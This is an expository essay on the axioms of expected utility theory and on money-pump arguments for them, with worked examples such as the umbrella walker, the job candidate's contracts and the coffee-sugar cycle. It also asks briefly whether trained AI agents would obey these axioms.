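# Which axioms of rational preference can be justified for goal-directed agents

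## Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The chooser gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest weighted average. Daniel Bernoulli distinguished utility from money in 1738 with an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. It may be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket that brings 20,000 ducats or nothing at even odds, but not for a pauper. The average payout is 10,000 ducats for both, so the same sums must be worth different amounts to each.

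Early in the twentieth century, some economists, including Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that numerical utilities meant anything. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns only the order of their preferences. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8, as Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and an average of such arbitrary numbers is meaningless. Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by looking at what people choose when the results are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his approach in 1944. They proved that if an agent's preferences obey a short list of rules, called axioms, then the agent acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function.

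An agent can obey some of these axioms and break others, so the question of whether a rational agent must maximise expected utility divides into separate questions about whether it must obey each axiom. For an artificial agent, whose preferences people design or train, we can also ask which axioms it will obey and which its designers should want it to obey.

### Outcomes, prospects and preferences

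Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk may stay dry with her hands free, stay dry but have to carry the umbrella, or get wet. If she also minds looking foolish, "wet" is too coarse a description, because getting wet after ignoring the forecast is worse for her than getting wet through bad luck.

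A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 40% chance of staying dry and free and a 60% chance of getting wet. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome. A mixture that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise is usually written pX + (1 − p)Y, where the plus sign joins the branches of the lottery and does not mean addition.

Every preference relation in the theory comes from a single one, "at least as preferred as", with the symbol ≽:

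- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y, and not Y ≽ X.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.
- Preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

Indifference and a gap look much alike from outside, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. A small improvement to one option can distinguish them, and without some such test the distinction would make no practical difference. Suppose someone can have an apple or an orange. If she is indifferent, adding a penny to the apple makes her prefer it to the orange. If she has a gap, she prefers the apple with the penny to the apple alone, but may well still have no preference between the apple with the penny and the orange. Gustafsson treats this insensitivity to small improvements as what distinguishes a gap, and he counts the agent as indifferent whenever the slightest improvement to one option would make her prefer it.

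We cannot tell from a single choice which relation holds. Someone who takes the apple may prefer it or may have picked at random. This is one of Schwarz's reasons for not inferring preferences directly from behaviour.

### The four axioms

Each axiom applies to all prospects X, Y and Z.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. In symbols, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
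- Transitivity: if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. In symbols, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leaves the preference between them as it was. In symbols, for every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some mixture is worse. In symbols, if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

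Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity forbids cyclic preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. It also forbids preferring milk to tea while being indifferent between tea and coffee and between coffee and milk.

Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries not depend on the part they share. If the walker would rather be dry with the umbrella than wet, she should also prefer "heads, dry with the umbrella; tails, dry and free" to "heads, wet; tails, dry and free", because tails gives the same outcome in both. The axiom has several versions of different strengths. Gustafsson's overall argument needs only the strict half (if X ≻ Y, then a mixture containing X is strictly preferred to the same mixture with Y in its place), which together with the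 other three axioms entails expected utility for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. A still weaker version, which only forbids the preference from reversing, is not enough.

Continuity excludes preferences of unlimited strength. In Gustafsson's example, a person violates it by preferring two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refusing any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

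### From the axioms to a utility function

The walker's three outcomes are B (dry without the umbrella, the best), M (dry with the umbrella) and W (wet, the worst). Suppose she is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of W. Von Neumann's method then gives B a utility of 1, W a utility of 0 and M a utility of 0.7. If she has to choose between a 50% chance of M and a 40% chance of B, with W otherwise in both cases, the first option has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the second 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so she should prefer the second. The same preference follows from the axioms, which don't refer to averages.

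Completeness and Transitivity rank the outcomes, so a best and a worst outcome can serve as the ends of the scale. *Measure of Morality* (2025), a mathematical treatment of egalitarian ethics, uses Transitivity to prove that the best outcome is strictly better than the worst unless the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes.

Independence then makes a larger chance of B better than a smaller one. Suppose one lottery gives a 40% chance of B and another gives a 35% chance, with W otherwise. Both contain a 35% chance of B and a 60% chance of W. The remaining 5% goes to B in the first lottery and to W in the second. Since B ≻ W, Independence requires 0.40B + 0.60W ≻ 0.35B + 0.65W.

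Continuity is the reason that M has a number. M lies between B and W, so some mixtures of B and W are better than M and some are worse. As the chance of B rises from 0 to 1, the mixtures steadily improve, so they pass M at exactly one point. The mixture at that point cannot be better than M, because by Continuity a mixture with a slightly lower chance of B would also be better than M, and the crossing would have come earlier. By the same argument in reverse, it cannot be worse than M. Completeness then implies that the walker is indifferent between M and this mixture. For this walker, the mixture gives B a chance of 0.7.

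The next move is substitution. She is indifferent between M and 0.7B + 0.3W, so by Independence she is also indifferent between 0.5M + 0.5W and the lottery that has 0.7B + 0.3W in M's place. In that lottery she has a 50% chance of a 70% chance of B, which is a 35% chance of B overall. Transitivity links the results:

0.40B + 0.60W ≻ 0.35B + 0.65W ∼ 0.5M + 0.5W.

So she prefers the 40% chance of the best outcome. The same procedure works for any lottery over finitely many outcomes. Replacing each outcome o with the mixture of B and W that the agent finds equally good, and multiplying the chances through, leaves a single lottery between B and W. Its chance of B is Σ p(o)u(o), the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, which is the original lottery's expected utility. An expected utility of 0.35 on this scale means that the agent finds the lottery exactly as good as a 35% chance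 of B and a 65% chance of W.

Conversely, an agent that ranks lotteries by their average utility obeys all four axioms. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem.

### The unstated assumption about compound lotteries

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.7 used none of the four axioms. It replaced a two-stage lottery, where the first draw may win a ticket for the second, with a one-stage lottery that has the same overall chances. Someone might not regard the two as equally good, because she enjoys the suspense of a second draw or hates sitting through it.

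Schwarz lists the missing assumption as a fifth axiom, Reduction of compound lotteries. Under this axiom, an agent is indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities. Gustafsson doesn't need to list it because he defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, so the two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent are the same prospect under two descriptions. *VNM Theorem*, a reference entry by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, allows gambles to have other gambles as prizes but still lists only four axioms, leaving Reduction unstated.

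Gustafsson's definition is tidy, but it moves the assumption into the description of outcomes. If the walker cares about suspense, the description of her final outcomes has to include it, so the two lotteries no longer lead to the same outcomes.

### Dropping one axiom at a time

An agent that breaks only one axiom still has preferences with a good deal of structure. Without Completeness, a set of utility functions can replace the single one, and X is at least as preferred as Y when every function in the set gives X at least as high an average utility. Without Transitivity, the agent may have no ranking, because its preferences may form a circle, which cannot be represented by assigning one number to each option. Without Independence, the agent may still rank all lotteries, but its attitudes to risk need not come from averaging the utilities of the outcomes. Without Continuity, the agent's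 values can form ranked tiers, in which a lower tier matters only when the options tie on every tier above it.

*Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) develops alternatives to expected utility theory for agents that violate Independence, keeping Transitivity in one chapter and dropping it in another.

Independence is easy to misread because expected utility theory already permits a good deal of caution. Schwarz considers someone who prefers £100 for sure to a 20% chance of £1,000, even though the gamble is worth £200 on average. Her preference fits the theory if £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for her, since the gamble's expected utility is then only 0.8. Economists usually model risk aversion this way, by assuming that extra money is worth less to people who already have more. Independence excludes a different kind of caution, which responds to how widely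 the whole lottery's results are spread and which no assignment of utilities to sums of money can reproduce.

### Limits of the theorem

Assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst was a convention, like marking the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100. A second utility function u′ represents the same preferences exactly when u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. On every such scale, M is 70% of the way from W to B. But calling M seven tenths as good as B is meaningless, because the ratio depends on where zero is set. Preferences alone also don't let us compare the walker's 0.7 with somebody else's.

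The spacing between utilities does matter, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with two versions of the umbrella case, both with a 60% chance of rain. If outcomes B, M and W have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 for leaving it at home. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4, compared with 4.4 for leaving it, so the advice changes even though the order of the outcomes is the same. When both versions are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 in each, because it gives a 40% chance of B and a 60% chance of W. Taking it guarantees M, which has a utility of 0.5 in the first version and one third in the second.

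The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates. The figure of 0.7 summarises preferences the walker already has. The theorem applies equally to an animal acting on habit, or a program that looks up its choices in a table, if its preferences have the right pattern. Unless utility is something more than this summary, it is a mistake to say that she prefers one lottery *because* it has the higher utility, since the utilities are derived from her preferences. Schwarz therefore states, as a separate premise in the argument for maximising expected utility, that the function in the theorem is the agent's true utility function. Someone who rejected that premise could accept every axiom and still hold that the figure of 0.7 reflects the walker's feelings about risk as well as the strength of her desires.

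The agent need not be selfish either. The axioms restrict the pattern of preferences but not their content, so a person who would rather give to charity than eat lavish dinners, or who would die to save her child, can satisfy all of them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given, as in a lottery with published odds. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which Fishburn believed to be the first complete theory of subjective expected utility, drops that assumption. Savage derives both a utility function and the agent's degrees of belief from preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts.

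Finally, the theorem establishes that two descriptions of a set of preferences are equivalent. It follows that an agent with a preferential gap or circular preferences has no utility function of the kind described, but not that the agent is any worse off. Schwarz treats the argument for expected utility as incomplete until someone explains why rational preferences should satisfy the axioms. He then examines the explanation that agents who violate them will make plainly bad choices when they face several decisions in a row.

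## What would justify an axiom, and how exploitation arguments work

Whether rationality requires an axiom, whether advanced AI will obey it, and whether designers should want AI to obey it are separate questions. An argument that settles one may not help answer the others.

Suppose a company trains a program to buy its paper, and the program ends up preferring supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. A philosopher might argue that this cycle is irrational because a clever middleman could design a series of offers that leads the program to pay for a contract it already had. The argument doesn't depend on such a middleman existing. If none does, the program's training and daily business may never penalise the cycle, so we have no reason to predict that it will disappear. The argument also doesn't show that the company should pay to remove the cycle, since limiting the program to one change of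 supplier a year might be cheaper. Conversely, if middlemen were exploiting such programs every week, the company would have a good reason to remove the cycle even if philosophers decided that it wasn't irrational.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. Its case against cyclic preferences does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects. The coherence argument predicts that advanced AI will maximise expected utility because anything else is exploitable, so it needs further premises about what training and competition do to agents. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), one prominent approach in AI alignment draws on rational choice theory to define human values in terms of human preferences. Designers who take this approach have to ask which axioms human preferences obey, as well as which ones the system should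 obey.

### Demski's three grades of support

Abram Demski, who wrote the LessWrong entry on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, sorts the support for axioms into three grades. An axiom earns the top grade if something bad happens to agents who break it. It earns the middle grade if breaking it merely seems wrong in itself. Axioms in the bottom grade are structural, which means that the only reason to assume them is that the proof needs them. He first graded the four axioms as follows:

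- Transitivity: top, because an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade in circles.
- Independence: middle, because it is intuitively compelling but he had seen no argument that breaking it leads to harm.
- Completeness: bottom, because most decision theorists ask only that an agent *could* fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking Transitivity or the other rational requirements.
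- Continuity: bottom, because he thought it attractive only to someone who already expects expected utility theory to be right.

These grades were provisional. Demski suspected that Independence deserved a higher one, and a reader soon sketched a scheme in which someone who violates it pays twice and gains nothing. In a sequel, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski derived as much as he could from exploitation arguments, though he still accepted Completeness without one, arguing that an agent has to choose something. Gustafsson claims to have full exploitation arguments for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and very nearly one for Continuity.

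The top grade is less secure than it looks. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, splits the classic argument into two steps, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality, and notes that philosophers have disputed both. A loss alone does not show that the loser was irrational. The second step therefore needs a judgement that some ways of losing are irrational, and that judgement belongs in Demski's middle grade.

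### Four ways of facing the same offers

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example in 1955. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate for an academic job holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. He pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

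The dean needs to charge the candidate only once. Let A⁻ be contract A minus a small payment. Gustafsson calls A⁻ a souring of A because it is certainly worse in one respect the candidate cares about and otherwise the same. If the payment is small enough, the candidate still prefers A⁻ to B. The dean offers C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. How the candidate responds depends on how he takes his later choices into account.

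- A myopic chooser treats each offer as if it were the only choice he would ever make. He accepts all three and ends up with A⁻.
- A naive chooser picks a plan whose result he finds acceptable, without asking whether he will stick to it. Because his preferences run in a circle, no contract is best, so he needs some other test. One rule rejects an option only if a rival beats both it and everything it beats. This rejects A⁻, because A beats A⁻ and also beats B, but it permits B. He may therefore plan to accept two trades and stop at B. By then A is out of reach and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he makes the third trade as well.
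- A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction: he predicts what he will choose later and works back from there. He sees that he would accept the last trade, so accepting the second one really means ending up with A⁻. He prefers C to that, so he would stop at C. He makes the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing.
- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out even where he would now choose otherwise had he not adopted it. He plans to keep A and refuses everything.

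So the standard money pump fails against anyone who looks ahead. The dean could make it work by keeping the later offers secret, but then the loss wouldn't show that the agent is irrational, since a rational person can also lose money to someone who knows more.

### A pump that works against foresight

*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), by Wlodek Rabinowicz, answered this difficulty with a pump in which the exploiter repeats the offers that the agent refuses. The pump works against sophisticated choosers, but it depends on a dubious assumption, which Rabinowicz and Gustafsson later criticised in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. To decide what to do first, the agent has to predict what she would do after making an irrational choice, and the argument assumes she would predict that she would be rational from then on. It is unclear why she should expect this of herself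 after choosing irrationally.

Their own pump avoids the problem by putting the payment first. The candidate holds A. The dean offers him A⁻ for it. If he refuses, the dean offers B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. Refusing the middle offer would therefore lead to C, so he would take B, which he prefers to C. Refusing the opening offer would then lead to B, so he takes A⁻, which he prefers to B. He thus pays for a contract he could have kept by refusing all three offers.

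Now we only have to assume that the candidate stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, at points he can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose he could reach the last offer that way. He would then take C there, and he would have known this at the middle offer, where he prefers B to C. So refusing B was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that he could reach the middle offer without an irrational choice. Refusing B there would be irrational, as just shown, so he would take it. He would have known this at the opening offer, where he prefers A⁻ to B. So refusing A⁻ was irrational, which again contradicts the supposition. His only rational choice is therefore to pay at the opening offer.

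One might object that keeping A was never an option for the candidate, because he can't make his later self turn down C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is the sensible choice for someone with these preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circular structure is why the candidate can't keep A.

### The shared premises

The central premise is the Principle of Unexploitability, that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. More exactly, an agent is irrational if she knows the whole series of offers and could carry out a plan of walking away from all of them, which would give her X, but instead follows a plan that gives her X⁻, a souring of X that she likes less. The payment need not be in money, and giving money away is not irrational if one doesn't care about having it.

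The principle compares the agent's result with what she would have had by walking away. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* uses a similar baseline and explains why it is better than comparing her with agents who have other preferences. Under that comparison, every possible set of preferences would look faulty, because an exploiter could reward irrational agents.

An agent might try to escape all money pumps by never paying for anything. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worse version of X to Y. This assumption may fail if she cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole coins. The exploiter can then ask her to accept a small chance of losing a coin instead.

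Another premise is that if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson's reason is that an agent's rationality doesn't depend on luck. Two candidates with the same circular preferences are equally irrational, even if only one of them ever meets a corrupt dean. The premise covers only possible situations, so each argument also has to assume that its series of offers could occur.

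Backward induction depends in turn on decision-tree separability, the principle that which choices are rational at a point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. So when the dean finally offers C for A, it makes no difference that the candidate has just refused B. Separability lets an agent remember past offers and use them to predict future ones, and only prevents abandoned options from counting for or against those that remain. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore overstates its complaint that separability denies agents a memory. But memory is also for carrying out earlier plans, and a resolute chooser with circular preferences would reject separability for that reason. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz grants that no one can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires resoluteness and questions whether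 being exploitable proves that someone is irrational.

Johanna Thoma finds a tension between these premises. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get what she then most prefers among the options still open, whereas condemning a whole sequence of choices makes sense if her preferences over the options open at the start determine her aims. Neither standard supports both backward induction and the condemnation of whole sequences. Thoma's target is a stronger principle than Unexploitability, but Gustafsson answers her. He sees no reason not to adopt both standards, since they never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, and he regards an agent whose preferences bring them into conflict as irrational. This reply will satisfy readers who already accept both standards, but someone who finds such preferences reasonable could just as well reject one of the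 standards.

### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

The upfront pump is forcing, meaning that the candidate's preferences require him to do what the dean wants at every step. In other pumps, the agent's preferences allow the exploitation but do not require it. Suppose the person with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange has the apple, and that there is also a gap between the orange and the apple minus a penny. An exploiter offers her the orange for the apple, then the apple back for the orange and a penny. Accepting either trade may not be irrational, and if she accepts both, she has lost a penny for nothing. But her preferences equally allow her to stop after the first trade, in which case the exploiter has only exchanged an orange for an apple.

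Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes, and he looks for forcing ones. The difference matters even more for predictions about AI. A sophisticated agent with certain preferences will take the loss in a forcing pump but only might in a non-forcing one, where a habit of breaking ties safely could be enough to prevent it.

### Exploiters are rare

Few people ever meet anyone like the dean. David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. He remarked that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that we can refuse to do business with those we recognize. Lewis thought that a person who would accept such bets is irrational even if she never loses money, because she has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. In *The Money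 Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Adrian Piper similarly reads the 1955 example as an illustration that makes an existing inconsistency obvious by attaching a financial loss to it.

If that is right, we should be able to find the fault without any trading. Gustafsson tried this in 2013 with a case in which the candidate is offered all three contracts at once. Whichever he takes, he prefers another. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers when he has three options. The candidate may be content with A when both B and C are available. Piper argues that whatever he picks from the three must be what he most prefers, so a single choice can't reveal a cycle. She assumes that choices reveal preferences, which many philosophers reject. Levy's objection is better because it doesn't need that assumption.

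In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers the objection that exploiters are rare with the principle that there is no rational luck. That is a good answer about what rationality requires, but it doesn't help someone predict how an AI system will develop or decide how to build one, since both depend heavily on how often exploiters turn up and how easily the system can avoid them. People seem able to avoid them. Gustafsson cites findings that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously, and says that those who escape by revising their preferences have learned the lesson of the argument. But there are easier ways to escape. Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that a victim could notice the pattern and refuse to trade any more, while keeping his circular preferences.

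### Describing outcomes more finely

Schick also suggested a more radical way to avoid exploitation. The upfront pump works because the candidate prefers A⁻ to B, but he might prefer B to A⁻ when he could have kept A. Since outcomes are supposed to include everything an agent cares about, he can treat getting A⁻ when he could have kept A as a distinct outcome. He can then refuse to pay and still prefer A⁻ to B in other circumstances.

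Some descriptions of this kind are reasonable. Levy discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. His reason is that staying at home seems cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If we count staying at home as a different outcome in each case, the cycle disappears.

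Relabelling outcomes is a problem because we could always do it. Whenever someone seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, we can distinguish C-rather-than-A from C-rather-than-B, and then no one can ever have cyclic preferences. We could explain away violations of Independence just as easily by treating a prize as a different outcome depending on which lottery it came from. Relabelling doesn't remove a preferential gap, but it would give an agent with gaps the same excuse for refusing the trades in a money pump.

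So the axioms need a rule for which differences make two outcomes distinct. Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rationally permissible to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson would treat them as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. The rules give different results when two outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap, where the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Broome's rule would count these as a single outcome, which is absurd.

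Gustafsson then argues that rationality does require indifference between A⁻ and A⁻-when-I-could-have-kept-A, because once A is gone, having been able to keep it is a sunk cost, and it is irrational to care about that for its own sake. This is persuasive when the candidate has already traded A away, but less so in the upfront pump, where he still has A when the dean asks for money. Gustafsson replies that the candidate can foresee that he won't keep A whatever he does now, so he should treat it as a cost that will be sunk. This seems a stretch when he is still holding the contract.

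Another difficulty is that some finely described outcomes can't appear in the offers a pump needs. Nobody can give Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. Gustafsson answers that what Maurice may reasonably care about is cowardice, and staying at home without being a coward is something he could in principle choose over mountaineering.

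All these replies depend on judgements about what is worth caring about, and Gustafsson admits that they depart from a purely formal theory. An artificial agent may not divide up outcomes in the rational way. If training has made a system averse to being cheated as such, we will mispredict its behaviour if we assume that it ignores sunk costs.

### Infinite series of offers

Exploitation arguments would also prove too much if they condemned agents with flawless preferences. Suppose someone simply prefers more money to less. An exploiter offers her a dollar for each trade in an endless series. She can stop at any point and keep the money, but if she never stops, she has to give it all back and pay a fee. Each trade looks worth making, but she ends up worse off if she makes them all than if she had refused to trade.

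Gustafsson replies that foresight protects her. If rationality required her to accept every trade, she would know at the start that accepting the first one leads to the fee. She should therefore refuse it, which contradicts the requirement. To show that rationality does not *permit* her to accept them all, he needs a stronger form of backward induction, which forbids an option if some rationally permitted way of continuing from it ends worse than every rationally permitted result of the alternative.

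It is harder to say what she should do instead. She can't adopt a policy of always ending such games at the first opportunity, because the exploiter could open by offering to go away for slightly less than the final fee, and she would then be paying for nothing. She could plan to stop after a googolplex of trades, but when she got there she would have no reason not to go on for another googolplex. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should keep what she started with, since she would not find any other stopping point compelling once she reached it. If she can randomise, a small fixed chance of refusing each trade guarantees that she will eventually stop, provided that she doesn't randomise again when the result is to refuse.

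Wherever she stops, one more trade would have made her richer. Even an ideal agent may therefore have to pass up a sure gain, which is why Gustafsson's principle only forbids agents from paying for what they could have kept. This makes the later arguments harder. To condemn a set of preferences, they must show that an exploiter can take something from the agent without giving anything up, not just that the agent can end up with less than it could have had.

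## Transitivity: preferences that run in circles

Suppose someone can have coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this example to show how reasons that each sound sensible can lead to circular preferences.

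Her preferences violate Acyclicity, the rule that if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then Xₙ is not strictly preferred to X₁. Transitivity is a stronger rule because it also constrains indifference. Suppose she stops worrying about her health and cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but she still prefers three to one. This pattern satisfies Acyclicity because it contains no circle of strict preferences, but it violates Transitivity, which would require one lump to be at least as preferred as three. Mongin notes that psychologists have found plenty of evidence of this pattern and often explain it by thresholds of perception.

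Three options can violate Transitivity in four ways:

- A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, a strict circle.
- A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, with one indifference.
- A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, with two indifferences, like the drinker who cares only about taste.
- A ≽ B ≽ C ∥ A, with a preferential gap.

### Exploiting a strict circle

Like the job candidate, the health-conscious coffee drinker can defeat the dean's three trades by looking ahead and stopping after the first. But she can still be exploited by what Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call the Upfront Money Pump, which puts the payment first. While she holds the cup with one lump, the exploiter asks for a penny. If she refuses, the exploiter offers her two lumps, and if she refuses again, three. She would accept two lumps rather than end up with three, so she pays the penny to keep her cup.

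Rabinowicz's earlier pump, with its repeated offers, requires the agent to have more trust in her own later choices. She is supposed to make three trades in a row, and the first is worth making only if she expects to choose well afterwards. Suppose she expects that after swapping one lump for three she would blunder and end up with three, whereas refusing would get her two. She prefers two lumps to three, so she refuses and never pays. Her pessimism is consistent, because she predicts blunders only after a first trade that would itself be irrational given what she expects.

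The Upfront Money Pump avoids this difficulty because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Once the agent follows the recommendation, she has no later choices to doubt. She needs to trust herself only at points she can reach without choosing irrationally, which is all that the proof by contradiction in the previous section assumed.

The exploiter can extend the scheme to longer circles by adding an offer for each extra option, and he can also raise the price. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* describes a version for an agent who would always pay one cent more for whichever option she prefers. The exploiter lines up about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before. The first offer is her own cup for $1,000,000.02, and by backward induction she should take it.

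The coffee drinker could avoid this result by resolute choice, if that is rational. Arif Ahmed proposed another way out in 2017, which he called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any option that might lead to a result she would have rejected in a direct choice among everything available. The coffee drinker would never choose one lump minus a penny if she could have one lump for free, so she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that this doesn't answer the proof by contradiction, since refusing still leads to an outcome she likes less than the one she would get by paying.

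He also has a pump that works on self-regulating agents. Suppose the coffee drinker holds a ticket for a random cup, with equal chances of one, two or three lumps. The exploiter offers to leave her alone for a penny. If she refuses, she draws her cup, and he offers, for two pennies, to swap it for the cup she prefers to it. She would accept the swap whichever cup she had drawn. Either way she ends up with a random cup, but she loses two pennies if she refuses the first offer and one if she pays. In a direct choice, she would have rejected both results in favor of keeping the ticket for free, so self-regulation can't rule out paying.

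Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* avoids backward induction. His agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and trades a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B plus some money for one of A. She prefers to make each trade whether or not she makes the others. But the argument assumes that the goods come in interchangeable units and that her preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many she already has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that one trade might affect how rationally she handles the next.

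### Circles that contain indifference

None of this yet shows that the drinker who cares only about taste can be exploited. She prefers three lumps to one. Suppose the exploiter starts her with three, asks for a penny, then offers her one lump instead, then two. At the last offer she could just as well keep what she has. So if she refuses the middle offer, she ends up with two lumps or three. Neither is worse than one, so she can safely refuse everything.

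The souring approach turns her preferences into a strict circle by attaching small prices to the cups. It assumes that if an agent is indifferent between X and Y, she prefers X to any souring of Y. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a penny and three lumps cost two pennies. She prefers the free cup to two lumps for a penny, because they taste the same to her. Likewise, she prefers two lumps for a penny to three for two pennies. If the sweeter taste of three lumps is worth more than two pennies to her, she also prefers that cup to the free one, and the Upfront Money Pump now works on her.

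The added premise is a special case of Transitivity, so the argument partly assumes what it is meant to prove. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this attitude behaves like a preferential gap, and that an exploiter can use the money pump for gaps against it. The disagreement is then about Completeness. A reader who thinks gaps are rational has no reason to accept the premise for the traveller. It remains very plausible for the coffee drinker, who can't taste any difference between neighbouring cups but cares about pennies.

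The eventwise approach uses no prices. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and each of three gambles gives a cup that depends on the colour:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second gamble | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third gamble | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The first gamble gives her a better cup than the second on red, and the two gambles give her equally good cups, by her own ranking, on blue and green. The second is better than the third on green and equally good otherwise, and the third is better than the first on blue and equally good otherwise. The added premise is a dominance principle: she should prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. So she prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and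 the third to the first.

The dominance premise does not presuppose Transitivity, and the usual counterexamples to Transitivity are not counterexamples to it. But it resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, so Gustafsson concedes that it may seem to assume part of what his later argument for Independence has to prove. For an agent with these cyclic preferences, it also conflicts with the attractive principle that only the chances of each outcome matter. If the colours are equally likely, all three gambles give the same chance of each cup, so that principle requires indifference between them. An agent who accepts both principles therefore can't have these preferences, even when there is no exploiter. But an agent who cares only about the chances and wants to keep the preferences has a principled reason to reject dominance.

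Mongin objects that the approach doesn't cover every agent. One agent may be certain that the wheel will never stop on red, which breaks the circle. Another may have preferences that change with the event. Mongin imagines a climber choosing between three mountains without knowing how fit he will be next year. He will find them all equally dull if he is very fit and equally horrible if he is unfit, so he prefers the highest to the lowest only if he is moderately fit. Gambles that depend on his fitness then produce too few strict preferences to make a circle.

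The obvious reply is to use a wheel instead. Mongin answers that the climber is still uncertain about his fitness wherever the wheel lands, so the colours alone don't settle his preferences. That seems too strong. If he already has preferences between the mountains while unsure of his fitness, and the wheel tells him nothing about it, he has no evident reason to rank the mountains differently when it lands on red than when it lands on blue. But the argument requires a device for generating events that he believes in and doesn't care about for its own sake.

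### Which results depend on Completeness

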